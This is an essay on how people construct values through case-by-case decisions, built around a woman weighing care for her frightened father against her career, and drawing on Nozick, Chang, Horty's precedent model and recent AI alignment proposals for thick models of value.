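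## Building values by reasoning from case to case

Ana's father has left the decision to her. She has already made many others about him, usually in a hurry and never with a table. Some philosophers think people build their values through decisions like these, by working out what a vague aim requires and then standing by the answer in similar cases. But the business students whose social security numbers influenced their offers for a keyboard also built values, and their prices were in a sensible order too. Defenders of this view have to explain why Ana could build her values better than the students built theirs.

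### Working out what a vague aim requires

In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their main contractor invested about half a billion francs in Aramis, a transport system in which passengers would enter a destination and ride there without transfers or stops. Millgram's *Specificationism* (2008) points out that nobody could start building from this description. No supplier could bid on a part until the designers had finished deciding what they wanted.

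"Being a good daughter" is just as thin a description. It might mean living with her father, or keeping a job that pays for excellent carers and visiting on Saturdays in a good mood. Ana can't look for the best way to be a good daughter until she has decided what would count as being one.

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends, not about the ends themselves, and many readers took him to mean that reasoning can only find means. Aurel Kolnai answered in 1962 with "Deliberation Is of Ends", which *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites for the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. Wiggins (1980) reads Aristotle differently in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*. A thing can contribute to an end by causing it, as a cloak contributes to keeping warm, or by being part of it. Someone who wants an interesting holiday mainly has to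 work out what would make a holiday interesting. Similarly, listening to a father's stories is part of being a good daughter, rather than a technique for becoming one.

In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) distinguishes this kind of reasoning from both applying a rule and finding means to an end. If Ana believed that a good daughter never leaves a frightened parent alone, she could deduce what to do whenever her father was frightened. But people rarely hold their aims so absolutely. Ana can instead make her aim more specific by deciding that being a good daughter includes making sure someone her father trusts is with him when he is frightened.

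Ana could have decided that she herself must be the person. In his earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson asks how anyone can avoid adding such details arbitrarily, and answers that the best version of an aim is the one that best fits the person's other aims. "Someone he trusts" fits better with Ana's work than "Ana herself", and it also fits her wish that her brother do his share.

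This test is sensible, but it may not always pick out one version. If exactly one version fits best, Ana's other aims already implied it, and she has only found out what she was committed to. If two versions fit equally well, she cannot use fit to choose between them.

### Giving reasons their weights

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who could either stay with his mother, who lived for him, or leave to join the Free French. Sartre thought no doctrine could settle the matter, and told the student he was free and had to choose. That advice is little help to someone who wants to choose well. Robert Nozick said more about what such a choice does.

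In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick argued that reasons often have no exact weights until someone decides. Suppose Ana once skipped an interview for a promotion because her father was frightened and had asked for her. On his account, she gave her father's fear and request more weight than the promotion by skipping the interview, whereas the usual view is that she compared weights her reasons already had. She also set a precedent, which she should respect in later decisions much as a judge respects earlier rulings, though Nozick thought of this commitment as tentative.

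Nozick saw that a decision like this could look random. He replied that it can be self-subsuming, meaning that in making it a person adopts a policy for weighing reasons, and the decision itself follows from that policy. Ana might adopt a policy of putting frightened people before her own advancement, and going to her father would follow from it. But going to the interview would have fitted a policy of putting her work first just as well. Nozick's reply explains how a decision can be consistent with the weights it creates, but not why one combination of decision and weights is better than another.

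Ruth Chang gives deciding a smaller role. In 2013 she distinguished given reasons, which come from facts about the options, from reasons that people create by committing themselves. Her father's fear gives Ana a reason to go to him whether or not she commits herself to anything. If her given reasons favour one option, she should take it. But if they don't settle the choice because her options are on a par, she can commit herself to one of them, which gives her a reason she did not have before. Someone who just picks an option and sees how it goes creates no such reason, so two people who move in with their fathers on the same day may differ in what they have reason to do the following week.

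### Values that depend on a point of view

Christine Korsgaard and Sharon Street are constructivists who hold that a person's reasons depend on her point of view as someone who values things, not on facts about value independent of anyone's point of view. This differs from the sense of constructivism in which preferences are basic and utilities are derived from them.

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard argued that reasons come from practical identities, which are descriptions under which people value themselves. Ana values herself as her father's daughter and as someone who is good at her job, and each identity gives her reasons and obligations. She could give up either identity, but Korsgaard thinks that anyone who values anything must also value her own humanity, and therefore other people's. On this view, Ana starts with at least one value that she cannot reason her way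 out of.

Street denies that any particular value follows merely from being someone who values things. A person's reasons to act depend on the values she starts with and on what those values entail, given the facts. If Ana believes she has conclusive reason to reach her father tonight and knows that only the night train will get her there, she can't coherently deny that she has a reason to take it.

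Korsgaard and Street explain what makes a value Ana's but leave open when it becomes settled, so neither view implies that her values come into existence when she reasons. Her starting values might already entail that she should move in with her father, even if she needs a month to see it. Her value would then be definite but unknown to her, though it would still depend on her point of view. She forms a new value only if nothing in her point of view already entails an answer.

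### When a reason changes sides

Nozick's idea that decisions set precedents seems to require reasons to keep their weight from one case to the next. Jonathan Dancy denies that they do. If Ana borrows a book from a friend, she normally has a reason to return it to him, but not if she discovers that he stole it from a library. Dancy thinks that any reason for an act in one case may be no reason for it in another, or even a reason against it.

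Her father's fear is usually a reason for Ana to go to him. But if he is afraid because he has begun to mistake her for a stranger, it is a reason to stay away and send her brother.

Dancy is a moral particularist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains that particularists think whether an act is right always depends on how the features of the situation combine, and not on moral principles. Their opponents would reply that Ana described her reason carelessly. They would say her reason was that her father had a fear she could relieve, and that this still favours going whenever it is present. The reply works for this example, but Ana could hardly have written that qualification before her father first mistook her for a stranger, and she may need others she hasn't thought of yet.

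Principles can be useful even if Dancy is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* separates whether moral truths rest on principles from whether people reason better with them. Sartre's student could think only about his own mother, or he could consider the principle that an only child should stay with a parent who has nobody else. A loose principle like this can direct his attention even if it has exceptions. Ana can likewise keep "go to him when he is frightened" as a rule of thumb, as long as she notices when it no longer serves its purpose.

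### Keeping a record of decided cases

Judges also have to follow earlier decisions while allowing for differences between cases. The encyclopedia quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who says every case is "potentially distinguishable" from earlier ones, but the law still requires practical consistency. The encyclopedia's example is surrogate motherhood contracts, which resemble an agreement with a babysitter in one respect and an agreement with a prostitute in another. Someone who reasons from cases has to decide which resemblance matters more.

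The philosopher John Horty has developed a formal model of how precedents constrain later decisions, which Ana can apply to her own choices. For each decision, she records the considerations on both sides, what she chose, and which considerations she based the choice on. When she skipped the interview, the promotion was on one side and her father's fear and his request were on the other. She acted on both his fear and his request, so together they now outrank the promotion.

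More exactly, let U be a set of considerations favouring one option and V a set favouring the other. An earlier decision ranks U above V if U includes every consideration that Ana acted on then and V includes only considerations from the losing side. A new decision is permissible if adding it to the record would not make two sets outrank each other.

If her father is frightened and asks for her again, and her only reason not to go to him is a promotion, her earlier decision settles the case. Going to the interview would contradict that decision, which ranked his fear and his request above a promotion. If he asks for her but is not frightened, the case is open, because one of the considerations she acted on is missing. It is also open if he is frightened and asks for her but a colleague is relying on her to finish a job, because her earlier decision didn't weigh his fear and request against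 a colleague's need.

Suppose she then decides two more cases, each of which settles a comparison between reasons. In the first, her father asks for her but isn't frightened, and she goes to a second interview instead because of the promotion. Some months later, he is frightened and asks for her when she has both a promotion and a colleague to consider, and she goes to him because of his fear and his request.

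| | Only a promotion at stake | Only a colleague relying on her | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is frightened but has not asked for her | Open | Open | Open |
| He has asked for her but is not frightened | Work | Open | Work |
| He is frightened and has asked for her | Father | Father | Father |

Her three decisions have settled five of the nine comparisons, including two she has never faced. In one, her father is frightened and asks for her, and only a colleague is relying on her. In the other, he asks for her without being frightened, and she has both a promotion and a colleague to consider. She may still decide the other four comparisons either way.

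The precedent Ana sets depends on her reasons as well as her choices. If she had skipped the original interview because of her father's fear alone, his fear would outrank the promotion in later cases, even when he had not asked for her. Someone who saw only that she missed the interview could not tell which precedent she had set.

The model also fits part of what Dancy says. It never gives fear a weight of its own, and it leaves a case open when there is a new consideration in favour of the side that lost before. But in the model, each consideration always favours the same option, so Ana would have to correct her record herself once her father began to mistake her for a stranger.

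Richardson would not expect much from such a model. Garver's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book of the same name, quotes Richardson's view that practical reasoning "cannot be usefully formalized" as having its own logic. Horty's model does usefully formalise what Ana's earlier decisions commit her to. But it cannot help her decide the four open cases, where she has to think about her father and her work in the way Richardson describes.

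### When the record would amount to a utility function

Ana's ranking grows with each new case she decides, but it can stay incomplete for a long time. With ten considerations on each side, there are 1,046,529 ways to weigh some considerations from one side against some from the other. If she chooses her father when all ten considerations on his side are weighed against one on the side of work, she settles only that comparison. If she chooses him when his fear alone is weighed against all ten on the side of work, she settles 523,776 comparisons, about half the total. She could therefore complete her ranking quickly by letting one consideration override nearly everything else, but that would commit her in hundreds of thousands of situations she had never thought about.

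Even a complete record would not be a utility function, because each of Ana's decisions compares considerations that she knows are present. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that her father will be frightened tonight, and she has to decide now whether to stay in her own city for a meeting tomorrow. Knowing that his fear outranks the meeting doesn't settle whether a 30 per cent chance of his fear does. To have a utility function, she would also need preferences between gambles, and those preferences would have to satisfy the axioms.

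Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, divides these axioms into coherence axioms and structure axioms. Coherence axioms, such as transitivity, limit how preferences fit together. Structure axioms require a complete ranking over a rich enough range of options, and every theorem of the kind he discusses needs an infinite range. Ana's preferences could satisfy the coherence axioms long before they satisfied the structure axioms. On the view that having a utility function is just having preferences that meet all the axioms, no finite list of decisions would give her one, because she would also need settled dispositions about cases she had not faced.

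Until then, if her preferences are coherent, a set of utility functions can describe her. Each decision that ranks two options for the first time removes the functions that ranked them the other way. Her ranking amounts to a single utility function once the remaining functions differ only in where they place zero and in the size of their unit.

That function might not be a sum of fixed weights. Suppose Ana had put her father's fear above the promotion, and his request above her colleague's need, but had gone to work when all four considerations were present. Her record would be consistent in Horty's model. With fixed weights, however, if fear outweighs the promotion and the request outweighs the colleague's need, fear and the request together must outweigh the other two. Ana may have had a good reason for her third choice, perhaps because she would have lost the job if she had missed an interview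 and let down a colleague on the same day. A utility function can represent her preferences by assigning a number to each whole outcome, but not by adding up one number for each consideration.

### Utilities that a further reason can overturn

Horty's procedure compares reasons without using numbers. In *Defeasible Decisions*, Loui (2013) uses numbers but treats them as conclusions that further reasons can overturn. He imagines deciding whether to rent an Alfa sports car or a small, cheap car with a utility of 2. There is a 40 per cent chance that his department will pay. Thinking only of the cost and the pleasure of driving, he gives the Alfa 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 3.4. Then he remembers that his chairman will be annoyed. The numbers fall to 8 and −4, which lowers the Alfa's expected utility to 0.8. This is less than 2, so he should rent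 the small car.

Loui accepts that considering more can reverse a decision, as it did when Ana compared the care home with moving in. He treats each calculation as an argument. A new argument defeats an earlier one if it uses everything in the earlier one and adds something relevant, and a later argument may defeat the new one in turn.

This raises the problem of when to stop deliberating. Ana could think about whether more thought would be worthwhile, and then about whether that question deserved any thought, without ever reaching a decision. Loui answers that nobody has to stop at the ideal moment. A person can reason about how long to deliberate, but at some level she has to accept the risk of stopping at the wrong time.

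Loui also proposes a default for values that nobody has worked out yet. The contributions of two features add up unless there is a reason to think otherwise. If smoking contributes −20 to a situation and cancer −50, the default for both together is −70, but someone may have a reason to put it at −60.

Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, reaches a similar default by considering how much an agent can store. Suppose 150 simple features of the world matter to someone. A ranking of all the combinations would need at least 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. If she instead stores a number for each feature and adds the numbers up when needed, she has to store only about 300, plus a note wherever features interact. In one of his examples of an interaction, a playful friend offers you a dish of ice cream only if you eat a dill pickle first.

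Pollock also thinks that an agent should judge a plan by its effect on all her other plans. Ana might be right that moving in with her father is better than visiting him at weekends, but still be wrong to do it if her salary pays for the night carer he would need anyway. She should weigh moving in, along with everything she would have to rearrange, against staying where she is, along with everything she could keep.

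Pollock's argument shows that people cannot store a complete ranking, but it doesn't show that they construct their values. An agent who adds up stored numbers is applying a rule she already has. She constructs a value only when she has to decide what to store or how two features interact. Ana has to do this when she asks how much she would value her father's company after a day spent washing and feeding him.

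Two recent papers on artificial intelligence propose recording the reasons for a person's values as well as the resulting preferences. Developers often train AI systems to satisfy preferences inferred from people's choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that expected utility theory does not explain how. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a list of preferences does not show whether someone puts her career before her relationships because she is ambitious or because she is giving in to social pressure.

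Edelman and his co-authors want what they call thick models of value, which would represent why people value things and how their values support one another. One existing approach, by Oliver Klingefjord and others, treats a value as something a person attends to when she makes a meaningful choice. The researchers interviewed people about how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. They wanted to learn what people would attend to in choosing their words, such as whether the answer was kind, whereas a list of preferences would record which advice each person favoured. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, but such models would capture Ana's reasons, which her table leaves out. If she recorded only that she skipped an interview, neither a machine nor her brother could work out what she would do on a day when her father was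 calm.

### Whether reasoning needs values to start from

One objection to all these proposals is that Ana cannot reason her way to a value without relying on values she already has, because even comparing cases requires a view about what matters in them. James Rachels described a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance and another who finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. Shelly Kagan replied that a factor may make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another. Anyone who carries a lesson from one case to the next must therefore have some idea, even if only implicit, of how the factors interact.

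The objection is correct that Ana starts with values, but this does not refute the constructive view. She loves her father, doesn't want him to be afraid, and takes pride in her work. These values rule out some options, such as leaving him without care, but they don't determine how much of her career to give up.

A sharper version of the objection is a dilemma. If Ana's starting values and sound reasoning together imply an answer, then the answer was definite all along, and she has discovered it rather than constructed it. If they don't imply an answer, whatever she adds to reach one is arbitrary.

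A defender of the constructive view should accept that Ana discovers her value whenever her starting values imply it. The view requires only that those values leave some questions open. In answering those questions, Ana adds something her earlier values did not require, but it need not be arbitrary like the effect of the digits. A student who learned that her digits had raised her offer for a keyboard would have no reason to keep to that offer. If Ana realized that she gives so much weight to her father's fear because she once sat with him through a bad night, she could still endorse that weight, since she learned that night what his fear is like. She had a reason for her decision, even though someone with the same values could reasonably have decided otherwise.

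### Whether commitment could justify anything

If deciding can create reasons, Ana might seem able to give herself a reason to do anything. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping, and *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) raises it for the idea that intending an end gives someone a reason to take the means to it. People could then create reasons, simply by an act of will, for things they otherwise had no reason to do. If Ana resolved to count the bricks in her father's street, she would have a reason to buy a notebook. Practical reasons are supposed to guide choices, and they could not do so if the choice itself supplied them.

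Chang's view avoids the worst form of this problem, because commitment creates reasons only when given reasons have run out. Ana has no given reason to count bricks and several to do something else, so committing herself to counting them could not make it reasonable. Committing herself to a weekend away also could not make it reasonable to leave a frightened man alone with a gas stove. Nozick's view is more vulnerable to the problem, unless he limits how much weight a decision can give to a poor reason.

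G. A. Cohen raised a similar objection to Korsgaard, using the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. If people's identities give them obligations, his identity may oblige him to hurt someone. Korsgaard accepted that he has an obligation of a kind, but thought that further reflection on the value of humanity would require him to give up the identity. Her reply depends on her argument that anyone who values anything must also value humanity. Street doesn't rely on that argument, and accepts that a perfectly coherent person with monstrous values could have reason to act on them.

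Street's conclusion is hard to accept as a general account of what people ought to do, but that difficulty matters less for Ana. She already cares about her father, and that care will limit what she can build on her starting values. Under Chang's restriction, she should also check whether her given reasons have run out before she settles the choice by commitment.

But if Ana can create a reason by committing herself, perhaps she can remove it by changing her mind. She could commit herself to her father in March, find the work dull in April and withdraw, and the commitment would never have bound her. The precedent model has the same weakness, because Ana set the precedents herself and can overturn them. Both views need to explain why she should not go back on her earlier choices. Part of the explanation may be that some goods take years, including a close relationship with her father, and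 a person who drops every commitment when it becomes tedious can never have them. This gives Ana a reason to be slow to withdraw, but it doesn't rule out withdrawing.

### Telling reasoning from rationalisation

Ana may have skipped the interview because she was dreading it, and only afterwards thought of her father's fear. She has reason to suspect this, because in experiments on choice blindness people sincerely explained choices they had never made. If she can't tell whether she is acting on a reason or inventing one, the reasons she has recorded may be excuses.

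She can test her explanation better by what it commits her to later than by how convincing it feels. A reason she acted on commits her in later cases, even when she would rather do something else. Suppose her father is frightened and asks for her again on the day of an interview she badly wants. If she goes to him, she is treating his fear and his request as reasons. If she goes to the interview, she needs to point to a relevant difference. In Horty's model, a difference releases her only if one of the considerations she acted on before is missing or there is a new one on the side of work, so being in a better mood this time would not release her.

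No two days are exactly alike, so someone determined to have her way could usually find a new excuse to choose work. But each excuse also goes into the record. If Ana says that a colleague's need outranks her father's fear and his request, she will have to help a colleague she dislikes on some other evening when her father is frightened and calls for her. The more excuses she makes, the more likely a new one will contradict an old one. Her brother could make the test harder by reading her record and predicting what she should do next before he knows what she wants to do.

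Passing this test would show that her father's fear guides her now, though it wouldn't prove that she skipped the first interview for his sake. On the constructive view, what guides her now matters more than her original motive, because a reason she first gave as an excuse can become one of her values if she keeps acting on it when it is inconvenient. If she were trying to discover a value she had held all along, her original motive would matter much more.

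### Mistakes that become precedents

Ana's first decision about her father's fear has influenced every later one, and it may have been a bad decision. She was tired when she made it, on the telephone outside a meeting room. When people considered a number before pricing an unpleasant noise, that number kept affecting their prices through repeated trials, and an early precedent could affect Ana in the same way. If her father had been frightened the first time but had not asked for her, she might have gone to the interview, and her later decisions might have been different.

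Some mistakes are easy to identify. If Ana learns that her father was not frightened, and that a carer said he was because she wanted to leave early, Ana can discard the case because her reason for acting was false. Other precedents fail because they omit something. Edelman and colleagues, drawing on earlier philosophers, suggest that one value improves on another if it corrects an error or omission in it. They suggest that a value can also improve on two conflicting values if it is more comprehensive and explains when each should take priority. For example, respect for the person one is talking to can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. Ana could replace "be with him when he is frightened" with "help him feel safe". This explains why she was right to go to him in the past, and why she should stay away on an evening when he takes her for a stranger.

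It is harder to say what makes a precedent mistaken if Ana had her facts right and overlooked nothing. She may feel, three years later, that she gave his fear too much weight. If her values are partly her own construction, there is no independently correct weight to compare hers with. She can still check whether the decision fits her others, and it doesn't if she has since refused several smaller sacrifices that the same reason supported. But if everything fits, overruling the precedent is a new decision rather than the correction of a mistake, and she should be as ready to explain it as she was to explain the old one.

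Courts overrule precedents sparingly, because people have arranged their lives around them. Ana's father may have arranged his life around her past decisions. If he let his evening carer go because Ana always came when he was frightened and called, she can't put things right just by deciding that she used to come too readily. His reliance on her is a new reason to go, even if her original decision was wrong. She can still change her practice, but she should find another carer and tell him about it before he next calls.
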